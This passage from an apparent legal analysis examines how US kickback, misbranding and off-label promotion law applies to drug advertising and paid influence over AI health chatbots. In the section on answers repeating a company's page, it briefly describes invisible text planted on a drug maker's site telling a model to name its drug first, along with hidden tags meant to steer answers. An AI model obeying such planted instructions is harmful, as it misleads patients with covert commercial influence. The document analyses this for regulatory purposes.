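Medical journals have long carried drug advertising. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in *Advertising* that journals should not sell ads meant to appear next to editorial content on the same product. It also says that ads should be easy to recognize and that editors should have the final decision on them. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, went further in its 2016 advertising principles, barring the sale of digital ads intended to appear next to an article on the same topic. It accepted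 that rotating ads might appear there by chance.

A migraine drug ad that appears because a doctor asked about migraine would break the JAMA Network's rule if that rule applied to AI tools. It is less clear whether the ad would break the ICMJE's rule, because the answer might not mention the advertised drug. If the ad appears before the tool has finished writing, the seller cannot know whether the answer will mention the drug.

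The ICMJE's guidance is voluntary and covers journals, so OpenEvidence is free to sell such ads. But the purpose of the rule applies to OpenEvidence too. A reader may take a neighboring article as support for the ad, and a publisher that can sell space next to a favorable article has a reason to produce one. An AI company decides which sources its tool retrieves and how the model treats them, even though no editor decides on each answer. Adopting the rule would be expensive for the company, since advertisers pay high prices largely to reach doctors who are thinking about a particular disease.

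### When an advertisement becomes a payment for the answer

The Anti-Kickback Statute is worded broadly enough to raise questions about some advertising, since a drug company that buys an ad is paying someone to help sell its product. In an ordinary ad, though, the doctor can see that the message comes from the seller, and the publisher makes no recommendation of its own. A Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague in 2014 that sponsored influence on clinical decisions had "legal implications", unlike a marketing program that displayed a banner, though this was the employee's opinion and not a court ruling. Regulations also protect some payments for services if the price reflects fair market value and does not depend on how much business follows.

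The Statement of Facts lists several features that made Practice Fusion's deal a kickback. The expected increase in prescriptions justified the price, Purdue's marketing department paid, its marketers helped design the alert, and the alert departed from medical guidelines. An ad-funded AI tool also takes money from marketing budgets, but it doesn't necessarily have the other features. The table applies this reasoning to hypothetical deals with the maker of brand A, a migraine drug that Medicare covers. A court might judge these deals differently.

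| What the maker of brand A pays for | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A labeled ad at a fixed price per thousand views, with no effect on the answer | Ordinary advertising |
| The same ad, at a price that rises with prescriptions for brand A | High risk, because the payment depends on prescribing |
| A suggested follow-up question, "Could brand A help this patient?" | Uncertain with a clear label; close to Practice Fusion's alert without one |
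| A higher place for its studies among the sources the tool retrieves | Probably a payment for a recommendation |
| Ads that it renews only after the tool's owner softens a warning about brand A | Probably a payment for the answer, even if the contract mentions only ads |

A drug company may still try to influence the answers by publishing its trials in journals that the tool uses, because this involves no payment to the tool's owner. An OpenEvidence adviser gave a keynote talk to people who do this work at the 2026 meeting of a society for medical publication professionals, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* (2026).

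Advertising text could also reach the model by mistake. That alone would not be a crime under the statute, which requires knowing and willful conduct. But if the tool's owner discovered that the error made the model favor advertised drugs, left it in place, and cited the extra prescriptions when selling the next campaign, the owner would then be selling influence over the answers, even though the error began as an accident.

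Prosecutors might find such a deal harder to prove than Practice Fusion's. The opioid option was visible in a fixed menu, and emails recorded who had asked for it. In an AI tool, the equivalent might be a small change to how the software ranks sources, or one sentence in the model's hidden instructions. Investigators would need the company's records of those changes, and to measure the effect they would need to run the same questions many times with and without the changes.

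## When a chatbot's answer counts as a drug company's promotion

The Anti-Kickback Statute applies only when someone pays for a recommendation. Much of agencies' work to influence chatbots involves no payment to the chatbot's owner, which leaves drug advertising law as the main federal restraint on drug makers. Under that law, a company is responsible for its own promotion, but it is difficult to decide when a chatbot's statement about a drug legally counts as the company's.

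### What the statute requires

Section 502 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lists what makes a drug "misbranded", and federal law forbids companies to ship misbranded drugs across state lines. A drug is misbranded if its labeling is false or misleading in any respect. A prescription drug is also misbranded if its manufacturer, packer or distributor omits required information, such as the brief summary of side effects, from any advertisement or descriptive printed matter "issued or caused to be issued" by that company.

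The FDA has to connect a chatbot's answer to a company that makes, packs or distributes the drug before it can treat the answer as misbranding. The maker of brand A, a hypothetical migraine drug, is such a company, and it is also responsible for what an agency does on its behalf. OpenAI and Google do not make, pack or distribute brand A.

The answer must also be advertising or labeling. As Chambers notes, the statute does not define advertising. The FDA's regulation, 21 CFR 202.1, instead gives examples, including journals, newspapers, radio, television and telephone systems. Labeling is defined broadly as written, printed or graphic matter on a product or its packaging, or "accompanying" it. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), which involved a health food seller who had shipped pamphlets separately from the products, the Supreme Court held that a text can accompany a drug without being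 physically attached to it, as long as the text supplements or explains the drug.

An assistant's account of how brand A prevents migraine attacks explains the drug in this way, but so does a pharmacology textbook, and nobody treats an independent textbook as the maker's labeling. In *Kordel*, the products and the pamphlets came from the same seller, and the Court mentioned their common origin. The FDA's regulation contains a similar limit. Brochures, films, reference books and similar material count as labeling if they contain drug information that the company supplied and are "disseminated by or on behalf of its manufacturer, packer, or distributor". A chatbot's answer can easily meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the company's role in producing it.

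### The FDA's test for online content

The FDA's draft guidance *Fulfilling Regulatory Requirements for Postmarketing Submissions of Interactive Promotional Media* (2014) covers blogs, forums and social networks. Under the draft, a company is responsible for promotion on sites that it owns, controls, creates, influences or operates, or that someone else runs on its behalf. Influence counts even if it is limited in scope. For third-party websites, the company's duties depend on how closely it is involved.

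| The company's involvement | What it should submit to the FDA |
|---|---|
| It only gives money, such as an unrestricted educational grant | Nothing |
| It supplies promotional text but has no say in where the text appears | The text it supplied |
| It suggests where its text should appear | The text and the surrounding pages |
| It collaborates on the content, or can edit, preview or review it | The site |
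| It pays a blogger to write about its drug | The blog |

A drug company is generally not responsible for posts by ordinary users, even on its own website, if it did not produce, influence or prompt them.

Companies must send the FDA their promotional material, with Form FDA 2253, when they first use it, and the agency wrote the draft to explain which online material they should include. Lawyers read the draft more broadly, and the March 2026 Chambers guide presents the draft's test as the FDA's general position on when a company is responsible for online content.

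The draft has little legal force. In April 2026, more than 12 years after publishing it, the FDA still marked it as a draft and "not for implementation". Final guidance does not bind companies or courts either, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency that administers them. To hold a company responsible for a chatbot's answer, the FDA would have to persuade a judge that the company had "caused" the answer "to be issued", as the statute requires. The draft's test of influence is looser, so a company could meet it and still not be responsible under the statute.

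### The company's own page

Brand A's product website is promotional labeling, and the maker is clearly responsible for it. Chambers reports that the FDA expects a drug website to show risk information on the same screen as claims about effectiveness and to link prominently to the full labeling. Both expectations still apply when the maker has arranged the page for chatbots.

GEO makes the filing duty harder to meet, because agencies keep rewriting the pages. After the first filing, the company needs to submit only the changed page or section, but it must do so for every change. A company that revised 20 pages every month would have 240 changes to submit in a year.

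The rules are less settled for text that only software processes, such as schema markup or sentences that a visitor cannot see. An argument by the maker that invisible text promotes nothing to anybody seems weak, because the text is written matter about the drug and the company put it there so that patients would get its message from an assistant.

### A paid article on someone else's site

If a drug maker pays a health news site to publish "Five ways to prevent migraine", and commissions the text or can review it before publication, the article counts as the maker's promotion under the FDA's draft guidance. A post praising the maker's drug on a patient forum also counts if an employee of the maker's marketing agency wrote it. In one of the draft's examples, a company's sales representative comments on a drug's release mechanism on an independent site, and the company must submit the comments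 to the FDA. The FDA recommends that companies identify such posts with their name or logo.

The exception for companies that only give money is narrow, because a drug company that hopes to appear in chatbot answers will usually want certain facts or phrases in the article, and asking for them counts as influence. A grant to a headache charity that writes whatever it likes would qualify for the exception, even if chatbots later cite the charity's page.

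News coverage is harder to classify. A drug company's press release about an approved drug is promotional labeling, according to Chambers, but a journalist's independent report on it is not. If the journalist sends the company a draft to check for errors, a literal reading of "review privilege" would make the company responsible for the report. A judge might well find that excessive, because the journalist can ignore the company's comments.

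The article's status is the same whether or not an assistant later repeats it. The repetition is a separate communication, and it raises the same problem as an answer drawn from the maker's own site.

### The company's own chatbot

A drug company can also put a chatbot on its product website, using a model licensed from OpenAI or another developer. Because the company runs the site, approves the chatbot's instructions and chooses the documents the chatbot retrieves, the answers are the company's communications, even though no employee wrote them. They do not count as independent user posts, though a patient's question might.

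The FDA has moved toward the same result through draft guidance on software that accompanies medicines. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance Outlining Its Regulatory Approach to Prescription Drug Use* (2023), the draft covered software that a drug company distributes, or has someone distribute for it, if the software's output "supplements, explains, or is otherwise textually related to" the company's drugs, which is the language of *Kordel*. The FDA would regulate this output, including anything the software presented to a patient, carer or health professional, as labeling.

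AgencyIQ's *Following a 2018 draft framework, FDA unveils long-awaited PDURS draft guidance* reports that some commenters objected that the FDA was treating software output as labeling because the software and its output accompany a drug, regardless of what the output contained. Under that approach, a reminder to drink water would be labeling if it came from the drug company's app.

The FDA finished the guidance on October 20, 2026. According to an FDA news release (2026), the agency will in most cases treat what a companion app displays to users as promotional material. The examples of standalone apps are symptom trackers, dose reminders and health coaching tools. Jared Seehafer, an FDA deputy commissioner, said companion apps were moving toward "tools that adapt to each patient", a description that fits a chatbot. A chatbot that answers any visitor to a public website may not be a companion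 app, but the company that owns it would still be responsible for it.

How the company should file the answers remains arguable. Companies submit Form FDA 2253 with a copy of the material when they first use it, but a chatbot writes something new for every patient. In 2014 the FDA offered companies some flexibility over real-time posts because of their volume, but people wrote those posts and the company could list them. For a chatbot, a company might submit the instructions, the source documents and a sample of answers. These would show the FDA how the company designed the system, but not what the chatbot told a particular patient.

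### An advertisement beside an answer

When a drug maker buys an ad that names brand A and what it treats, the prescription drug advertising rules apply in full. Chambers notes that the FDA expects risk information even in sponsored links and other formats with little space. Such ads can currently appear in Google search but not in ChatGPT.

The drug company is also responsible for headlines that it lets a platform's tool rewrite, because the tool is used on the company's behalf. Responsibility is less clear for the neutral introduction that OpenAI's model writes for an ad, because the advertiser neither requests nor sees it. But OpenAI adds the introduction as part of delivering a paid ad, so the FDA could reasonably argue that it appears on the advertiser's behalf.

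If the chatbot's answers and ads come from separate systems, the answer above an ad is not the advertiser's, but it can still affect the ad's legal position. Under US rules, a "reminder" ad, which gives a drug's name but no use, dose or claim, does not have to describe risks unless the drug's labeling carries a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Suppose a reminder ad reading only "Brand A (genericamine)" appears beneath an explanation of how to prevent migraine. The reader learns from the answer what the drug is for, which the ad could not state without losing the exemption. If the drug's maker had no say in where the ad appeared, it could reasonably claim that it had advertised only a name. But if it had asked for the ad to appear in conversations about migraine, the FDA could argue that it had conveyed the drug's use through the placement.

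Under the 2014 draft, a company that suggests where its promotion appears should submit the surrounding pages so that the FDA can judge the promotion in context. This would be difficult for an ad in a chatbot, where the surrounding page is a patient's private conversation, which OpenAI does not share with advertisers. The drug maker could submit only the ad and a description of its targeting.

### An answer that repeats the company's page

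Suppose a patient asks ChatGPT how to prevent migraine attacks. The chatbot retrieves five pages, including one from the website of brand A's manufacturer. It writes that people taking brand A had "about four fewer migraine days a month", which is the manufacturer's wording. The manufacturer has not paid OpenAI and does not know about the conversation.

If the claim is misleading, the FDA can act against the page that contains it without settling who is responsible for the chatbot's answer. Correcting the page may also improve later answers.

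The argument for treating the answer itself as promotion starts with the draft's wording, which makes a company responsible if it exerts influence "in any particular". GEO agencies sell such influence. If an agency counted how often assistants named brand A before and after its changes, those counts would be good evidence of purpose. The search experiment by Chen, Ren and colleagues showed that pages can cause recommendations.

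But the same reading would make drug companies responsible for almost everything an assistant writes about their products. Manufacturers write the approved labeling for their drugs, so even an answer based entirely on the official text uses the company's words. A sensible test has to distinguish influence over the information available to a writer from influence over the writer. Most of the draft's examples involve influence over the writer, in which a company pays a blogger, reviews a site's text or suggests where its message should go. A company that supplies material and has no other influence over the text is responsible only for what it supplied.

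The maker also could not carry out the duties that apply to promotion, because it cannot submit an answer that it has never seen, add a missing warning to it or withdraw it. A law that required these things would be hard to obey, so a judge would have reason to doubt that "caused to be issued" covers such an answer. An ordinary answer that repeats the maker's page is therefore probably not the maker's promotion, even if the maker made truthful information on the page easier for chatbots to find.

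Hidden instructions would strengthen the FDA's position. If the maker's page contains invisible text telling the model to name brand A first, the maker has done more than supply information. The closest comparison in the draft is the company that suggests where an independent site should place its message. Hidden text rarely worked on health questions in the search experiment, and the FDA would have to show that it affected a particular answer before attributing that answer to the maker. Even without that proof, the hidden text would be evidence of the maker's intentions.

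According to Chambers, unbranded pages should look different from branded promotion and appear physically separate from it. A maker can comply by running one website about migraine and another about brand A, but an assistant can still retrieve both and combine them in one paragraph. Because the maker did not combine them, its disease page should keep its exemption. This defense is weaker if the maker's agency tested the two pages together and adjusted them until assistants' answers about the disease went on to mention the drug.

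A company can also become responsible for an independent chatbot answer by later endorsing or sharing it. Chambers cites an FDA warning letter to Zarbee's, a supplement maker, to show how companies may have to answer for users' comments if they "like" them, share them or reply with approval. The letter gives the agency's view and is not a court ruling, but its reasoning is easy to apply to chatbot answers. If the maker of brand A posts a screenshot in which ChatGPT calls its drug the best choice, it is using the answer as promotion. It would need evidence for the claim and would have to present the drug's risks, whatever led ChatGPT to give that answer.

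### An answer changed at the company's request

The maker of brand A may find that an assistant gives an outdated maximum dose for the drug and ask the AI company to correct it. The correction protects patients, but the maker has also influenced what the assistant writes, and the 2014 draft contains no general exception for influence with a good purpose.

The FDA addressed corrections in a separate draft, *Addressing Misinformation About Medical Devices and Prescription Drugs* (2024), which replaced a 2014 version. It covers what the agency calls tailored responsive communications, in which a company answers false, inaccurate or misleading online statements about its approved product. According to Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Online Misinformation Plan Draws Medical Industry Concerns*, the FDA does not intend to enforce its promotional labeling, advertising and filing requirements against companies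 whose responses follow the draft. The draft was still not in effect in March 2026.

The definition of misinformation in the FDA's draft guidance could include a chatbot's answer. The misinformation has to come from an independent third party, which the draft defines as "a person or entity not acting on behalf of the firm", as quoted in Haynes Boone's *FDA Guidance for Addressing Misinformation Online*. OpenAI is an entity, and it is not acting for the maker of brand A when it answers a patient's question. That holds even if the maker buys advertising from OpenAI, as long as the advertising doesn't affect the answers. The definition covers misinformation that a third party creates or disseminates, so the FDA would not have to decide whether OpenAI or its model "created" the error.

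The procedure works much less well for chatbots. The FDA's examples of people whose statements a company might want to answer include celebrities and health care providers. If a celebrity posts a wrong dose, the company can reply under the post, where the same audience will see it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), a tailored response has to identify a specific online communication. An assistant may give the wrong dose to only some patients, in private conversations where the company cannot reply. The company could publish a statement that some assistants give an outdated dose, with an example and its date, but most of the people who received the error would never see it. Bloomberg Law reports that comments on the draft urged the FDA to consider the rise of AI.

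A private request to the AI company is not a public reply, so the draft's enforcement policy may not cover it. The drug company's responsibility would then depend on the details of the request.

When a drug company asks an AI company to correct a wrong dose, the safest request identifies the error, encloses the current approved labeling and lets the AI company decide how to fix it. If the AI company checks the labeling and changes how its assistant retrieves doses, it is responsible for both the decision and the new wording. The FDA would have little reason to object to an answer that matches text it approved.

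If a drug company supplies replacement sentences and the AI company adopts them, the drug company has created part of the answer. A standing arrangement that lets drug companies preview answers about their products would go further, because the 2014 draft lists preview and review privileges as grounds for responsibility. Even if the AI company set up the arrangement to improve accuracy, its answers could become the drug companies' promotion.

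A drug maker might also combine a correction with promotion, asking in the same message for the right dose and for a sentence saying that brand A works faster than brand B. If the assistant had not mentioned speed, the comparison is not a correction. If later answers include it because the maker asked, the FDA would have a much stronger argument that it counts as the maker's promotion than if the assistant had found the claim on the maker's website.

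### What regulators have announced

The most direct official reference to chatbots is one line in a September 2025 fact sheet from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA. The fact sheet was part of a campaign against misleading drug advertising. In it, HHS promised to expand oversight "to encompass all social media promotional activities", and its examples included "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions", influencer partnerships and targeted advertising.

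HHS did not specify in its fact sheet whose chatbots it meant. Because the line appears under promotional activities, it most naturally covers a drug company's own chatbot, or social media posts that a company writes with AI. The line does not establish that an independent assistant's answer is promotion, and a fact sheet cannot add to the statute. HHS said that the FDA would rely on existing authority but take "a more expansive reading of its authorities". Covington, a law firm that represents drug companies, noted that many details of the campaign remained uncertain, including whether some measures were legal.

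Six months later, Jason Cober, who spent eight years as a lead project manager in the FDA's promotion office and now works for a consultancy, told a conference that there was still no FDA guidance on how to use AI in drug promotion. "We kind of have to make inferences about what the agency is thinking," he said (Eglovitch, 2026, *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion*). The FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI in drug development did not cover advertising. Cober was talking mainly about companies that use AI to draft and check promotional material, which raises simpler questions than answers from an assistant that the company does not control. The October 2026 guidance provided some of the missing instructions, for software that drug companies distribute with their medicines.

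The FDA might instead regulate an assistant as a medical device, which would place duties on the AI company even if it had no link to a drug maker. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Software is a device only if its seller intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. In 2023, *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In*, an article from the law firm Mintz, argued that general chatbots fell outside this definition, partly because developers presumably did not train them specifically for medical questions. OpenAI now trains its models for health conversations, which weakens that part of the argument. The other part still stands: a chatbot generally does not become a device just because its developer knows that people use it for medical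 advice.

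## Off-label uses in chatbot answers

A chatbot's answer that recommends a drug for an unapproved use can matter legally to the drug's maker even if the maker did not promote the drug through that answer. The law on off-label promotion depends on which uses a company intends for its drug, and prosecutors can prove intent with internal documents as well as advertisements. GEO work produces many internal documents, including lists of test questions and targets for how often a drug should appear.

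### How off-label promotion becomes unlawful

No federal statute expressly forbids off-label promotion, but under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is misbranded if its labeling lacks adequate directions for use. For a prescription drug, the labeling must give doctors the information they need for every use the company intends.

Suppose the FDA has approved brand A only for preventing migraine, and its maker tells doctors that it also works for cluster headache, which causes severe pain around one eye. An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 201.128, defines a drug's intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labeling. The maker's statements are evidence that it intends brand A for cluster headache. The labeling has no directions for that use, so the drug is misbranded. The maker can't add those directions until the FDA approves the new use.

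The FDA looks well beyond advertisements for evidence of a product's intended use. In *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), a rule in the Federal Register, it refused requests to consider only promotional claims. It cited earlier cases in which the evidence included marketing memos, shipping orders and statements in training sessions. In one case, people sold balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert, and the setting made the intended use clear to buyers without a label.

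Under one limit in the 2021 rule, the FDA does not treat a company as intending an unapproved use solely because the company knows that doctors prescribe its drug that way. The law firm Sidley, in *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations* (2021), still criticized the FDA's reliance on any "relevant" evidence as "potentially standardless". Another firm, Skadden (2021), advised drug companies to be careful even with truthful statements that go beyond the labeling.

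### What the free-speech cases decided

The First Amendment protects advertising, though less strongly than political speech. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns illegal activity. To restrict other commercial speech, it needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without limiting more speech than necessary. Off-label promotion is hard to classify under this test because a doctor may lawfully prescribe brand A for cluster headache, but its maker is not allowed to market it for that use.

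In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Without the doctor's consent, pharmacies could not sell these records for marketing, and drug makers could not use them for that purpose. The Court held that the law called for "heightened" scrutiny because it singled out one kind of message and one group of speakers. It did not rule on off-label promotion or the FDA's powers. The FDA points out that the Court still applied the commercial speech test from *Central Hudson*, and that several appeals courts have since held that the test survives.

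*United States v. Caronia* (2012) dealt directly with off-label promotion. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for unapproved uses such as fibromyalgia to a doctor who was secretly working with the government. A jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug, but the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont overturned the conviction two to one because prosecutors had treated his speech itself as the crime. The court held that the government could not prosecute drug makers or their representatives merely for speech promoting a lawful off-label use of an approved drug. It did not protect false or misleading claims or strike down the misbranding law. In a 2016 case against Pfizer, the same court confirmed that *Caronia* had left open whether prosecutors could use promotional speech as evidence of intent.

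In *Amarin v. FDA* (2015), Amarin sued the FDA before the agency had taken any action against it. The company sold Vascepa, a drug made from fish oil, for patients with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of blood fat. It wanted to tell doctors about a trial in patients with less extreme levels. A New York trial judge read *Caronia* broadly and granted a preliminary injunction, holding that truthful and non-misleading speech alone could not be the basis for a misbranding case. The judge reviewed Amarin's proposed statements and approved specific wording. The ruling did not cover misleading statements or conduct other than speech, and it does not bind other courts. The parties settled the following year.

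The FDA maintains that the *Amarin* court misread *Caronia*. It cites decisions from other courts that allow speech as evidence of intent. A federal appeals court in Boston later took the same position in *United States v. Facteau* (2023), a medical device case. A company's protection may therefore depend on where prosecutors bring the case. Both *Caronia* and *Amarin* also involved speech to doctors, who can judge a clinical trial better than most patients.

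### A known reader and a complete document

The FDA allows drug companies to share off-label information in certain ways, two of which matter for chatbots. The FDA guidance *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) covers the first. Under it, a company may approach people who prescribe or administer medicines and give them a journal article, clinical guideline, textbook or material from a medical reference service. Journal articles must be complete, and the studies must be scientifically sound.

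The company should also state that the FDA has not approved the use, name the approved uses, and provide the current labeling. It should disclose serious risks, any authors it paid, and sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion. If the company follows these recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication "standing alone" as evidence of a new intended use. The guidance is final but not binding. When the FDA published it, the agency noted on the cover that it was not yet for implementation because its paperwork requirements were still under review.

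A company should put material on off-label uses on a separate web page from its promotion and not link to it directly from promotional pages. The separation is meant to stop doctors from confusing approved and unapproved uses, but an assistant can combine the two pages in one answer, just as it can with branded and unbranded pages.

The second channel covers questions that the company did not prompt, and both patients and doctors can use it. Under the FDA's *Responding to Unsolicited Requests for Off-Label Information* (2011), which is still a draft, the company's medical staff may reply privately to the person who asked. The reply should answer only the question and come with complete copies of the relevant papers, including any that cast doubt on the use. The company should record the person's name, the question and the reply. If someone asks about brand A and cluster headache on a public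 forum, the company should post only its contact details and a link to the labeling. If the person asks which drug can treat cluster headache, without naming brand A, the company should not reply.

The FDA designed both channels for companies sending a complete document to a recipient they can identify. A chatbot may retrieve two paragraphs of the document and give a patient one sentence. The company doesn't know who asked, and the patient may never see the disclosures. The funding disclosure matters because, as the guidance notes, reviews have found that company-sponsored studies tend to favor the sponsor's product.

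A company can't easily fix this by sending a chatbot's answer to doctors. Under the guidance, companies can share material from searchable reference services such as UpToDate, but it should come from an independent publisher, be written by experts and go through the publisher's normal review. An answer a model has just written has no expert author, even if experts wrote every paper it cites.

The company's own chatbot can hold a private conversation with one person, as the 2011 draft recommends. However, the draft treats a company website as soliciting off-label questions if visitors' search terms can bring up off-label information they did not ask for. A company chatbot would similarly give unrequested off-label information if it answered a question about brand A's migraine dose and then mentioned cluster headache.

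### From a trial paper to a patient's answer

Suppose brand A's maker runs a trial in 200 adults with cluster headache. Weekly attacks fall from 16 to 9 among patients who take brand A and from 16 to 11 among those who take a placebo. That is a drop of seven with the drug and five with the placebo, so the drug's advantage is two attacks a week. The company publishes the results in an open-access journal, partly so that chatbots can find them.

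Publishing the trial is not promotion. Chambers lists scientific publications as a permitted form of scientific exchange. The choice of journal is also poor evidence of intent, because researchers with nothing to sell also want others to find their work.

The company next posts the complete paper on its website for health professionals, with the recommended disclosures. This fits the 2025 guidance, so the page alone should not count as evidence of a new intended use. The guidance also lets the company add its own summary if the summary gives the trial's results and their limitations. The summary may not include slogans such as the FDA's example, "it's the best option for your difficult-to-treat patients!"

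Many professional sites ask visitors to confirm that they are health professionals. If the company keeps that step for people but deliberately lets assistants skip it, a prosecutor could argue that the company wanted the material to reach patients. Letting ordinary search engines index the paper would be weaker evidence, since doctors use search engines and assistants too.

Then an agency prepares the page for assistants by splitting the summary into short passages that make sense by themselves. One reads, "Brand A reduced cluster headache attacks from 16 to 9 a week." The sentence is accurate but misleading without the placebo result, and the guidance would no longer protect the page. The agency could use the same layout responsibly by including the placebo result and the words "not approved for cluster headache" in every passage. An assistant might still drop them, but that would be less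 likely.

The agency also adds hidden tags to the page. The FDA has objected to similar tags on supplement sellers' websites since 2008, according to *FDA Cracks Down on Companies Using Search Engine Promotion Tactics* (Gaffney, 2014). In a 2013 letter, the FDA objected that typing "cancer" or "diabetes" into a seller's search box brought up products, which implied that they treat those diseases. RAPS describes another case in which the FDA said a company had used tags such as "heart disease" to bring consumers to its websites. The law firm AGG reports in *With One Warning Letter, FDA Demonstrates Many of the Ways* that the FDA has also counted citations to scientific papers against a supplement seller.

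These letters are the closest precedent for GEO, but they are not court rulings, and the sellers' products had no approved medical use. In several letters, the tags only "supplemented" more explicit claims. A tag reading "cluster headache" is accurate on a page with a paper about cluster headache, while one reading "best cluster headache treatment" is a claim about the drug.

Finally, a patient asks ChatGPT, "What can I take for cluster headaches?" It retrieves the page and replies that brand A cut attacks from 16 to 9 a week, without mentioning the placebo or the drug's approval status. The answer is probably not the company's promotion, for the reasons given in the previous section. But the rule on unsolicited questions doesn't protect the company's page, because the page is not a private reply to anyone's question. If the company had run an advertisement encouraging patients to ask a chatbot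 about brand A for cluster headaches, the FDA would consider their questions solicited.

In a misbranding case, the FDA could use the company's page and internal records to show that the company was selling brand A for cluster headache. The chatbot's answer would help show that the company's plan had worked, but the FDA wouldn't have to prove that the company wrote, requested or even saw it.

### Whether GEO records prove intent

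Courts can look beyond what a company has published for evidence of intent. According to the Federal Register notice, one federal court called it "absurd" to limit the evidence to published material. An agency's private reports and emails can therefore count, though how much they prove would depend on what they record. The table applies the FDA's reasoning to hypothetical files about brand A. No settled case law covers such records, and a court might weigh them differently.

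| Record | Likely value as evidence of intent |
|---|---|
| Test questions on cluster headache, used to find dangerous errors | Weak |
| A report that many patients ask assistants about brand A for cluster headache | Weak alone, because it shows only knowledge |
| A marketing target to raise brand A's mention rate in cluster headache answers from 5% to 30% | Strong |
| An email proposing to remove "not approved" because it reduces mentions | Very strong, especially if the company agreed |
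| A request that an AI company tell users the drug is not approved for cluster headache | Evidence against intent |

The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns against what it considers excessive regulation, argues in *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022) that data on market demand for an off-label use show only awareness of that use. A list of patients' questions is similar. The FDA has also said it would not infer intent solely from such knowledge combined with a communication that follows the 2025 guidance. A company could therefore monitor cluster headache questions and post the paper in line with that guidance, and those two facts alone would not be enough to prove intent.

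A target is different because it records what the company wants to happen. The company could reply that it was measuring awareness of its research, not seeking sales. That would be more believable if its medical department had set the target and also tracked whether answers mentioned the placebo result, and much less believable if the marketing department had set it and attached a sales forecast.

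In New York, the company would probably cite *Caronia* and *Amarin* and argue that its page was truthful. But the appeals court there has not ruled out letting prosecutors use speech as evidence of intent. Neither decision protects a misleading passage, such as the one that left out the placebo result.

### How often assistants suggest off-label uses

Few studies have measured how often assistants suggest off-label uses. The most direct measurement is in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024). Lopez-Martinez, then at Amazon, tested Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The test combined each of 143 known off-label uses of 35 medical products with 100 question templates, producing 14,300 questions. The model received each question along with the product's label.

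Software then compared the answers with an FDA labeling database and flagged 15.4% of them as recommending an off-label use. For example, the model linked the antipsychotic quetiapine to insomnia and the blood pressure drug prazosin to nightmares in post-traumatic stress disorder. In a check of 2,000 answers against human judgments, about 86% of the flags were correct, and the software caught about 80% of the true cases. If that sample was representative, correcting for both kinds of error gives a rate of about 16.4% (15.4 × 0.8575 ÷ 0.8047).

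Every question in the test concerned a known off-label use, so the share of ordinary drug answers that suggest an off-label use could be much lower than one in six. The software checked only for unapproved conditions, so it missed off-label doses and age groups. Lopez-Martinez calls the flagged answers "off-label promotion", but an independent assistant's suggestion isn't promotion in the legal sense. The study did not measure how often the model told users that a use was unapproved.

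*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent study of treatment advice, does not fill that gap. It tested 41 models on 19 mental health cases, each written as if by a doctor, a relative or the patient, and collected 35,055 answers. It recorded which treatments the models recommended, whether they advised seeing a professional, and whether they included a medical or AI disclaimer, but not whether the FDA had approved a drug for the condition. An answer could include both a disclaimer and advice to see a professional without saying that the use was off-label.

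The models often gave doctors detailed advice, as a colleague would, and gave patients and relatives simpler, more hedged advice. When the researchers asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, the models more often named options they had themselves rated as poor first choices, though usually with conditions. This suggests that a patient who asks "are there any meds you would recommend?" may hear about less suitable drugs than one who asks what to do.

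The researchers plan to release all the answers, which would allow a better measurement. One-fifth of them (7,011) respond to the question about medication. Others could compare the drugs in those answers with the approved labeling and count how often the models disclosed an off-label use. The cases include anorexia nervosa and borderline personality disorder, which have long had no FDA-approved drug, so almost any medicine a model recommended specifically for either condition would be off-label.

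### When off-label information is good medicine

A high rate of off-label suggestions isn't necessarily a sign of bad advice. Lopez-Martinez cites an estimate that up to a fifth of prescriptions are off-label, and the FDA acknowledges in its 2011 draft that an off-label use may be the recognized standard of care. An assistant that mentioned only approved uses would never suggest amitriptyline to someone with migraine, and would have little to offer people with rare diseases that have no approved treatment.

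Lopez-Martinez proposes that models strictly follow product labels, which would prevent some dangerous suggestions. But companies have little reason to seek approval for new uses of old generics, so strict adherence could also steer patients toward newer, more expensive drugs, even where good evidence supports a generic.

The opposite mistake can be deadly. The FDA's 2025 guidance describes how doctors once widely believed that using drugs to suppress minor heart rhythm problems after a heart attack would help patients live longer. A controlled trial later found that patients who took the drugs died at about two and a half times the rate of those who did not. An assistant that relied on older articles could have repeated the earlier advice and cited many apparently respectable sources.

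Patients need to know that a use is off-label and how good the evidence for it is, because off-label uses include some that guidelines recommend and some that trials have shown to be harmful. In the cluster headache example, a useful answer would state that brand A is not approved for the condition, give the two-attack advantage over placebo, and mention approved or better-tested treatments.

Commercial influence makes such answers harder to produce because the off-label uses that companies publicize are not necessarily the best supported. A company has a reason to publicize an unapproved use of a patented drug, but usually little reason to do so for a cheap generic that many firms sell. If this publicity determines what assistants retrieve, patients could hear more about brand A for cluster headache than about amitriptyline for migraine, even if the evidence for amitriptyline is stronger.

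## What happens to fair balance when a chatbot rewrites the text

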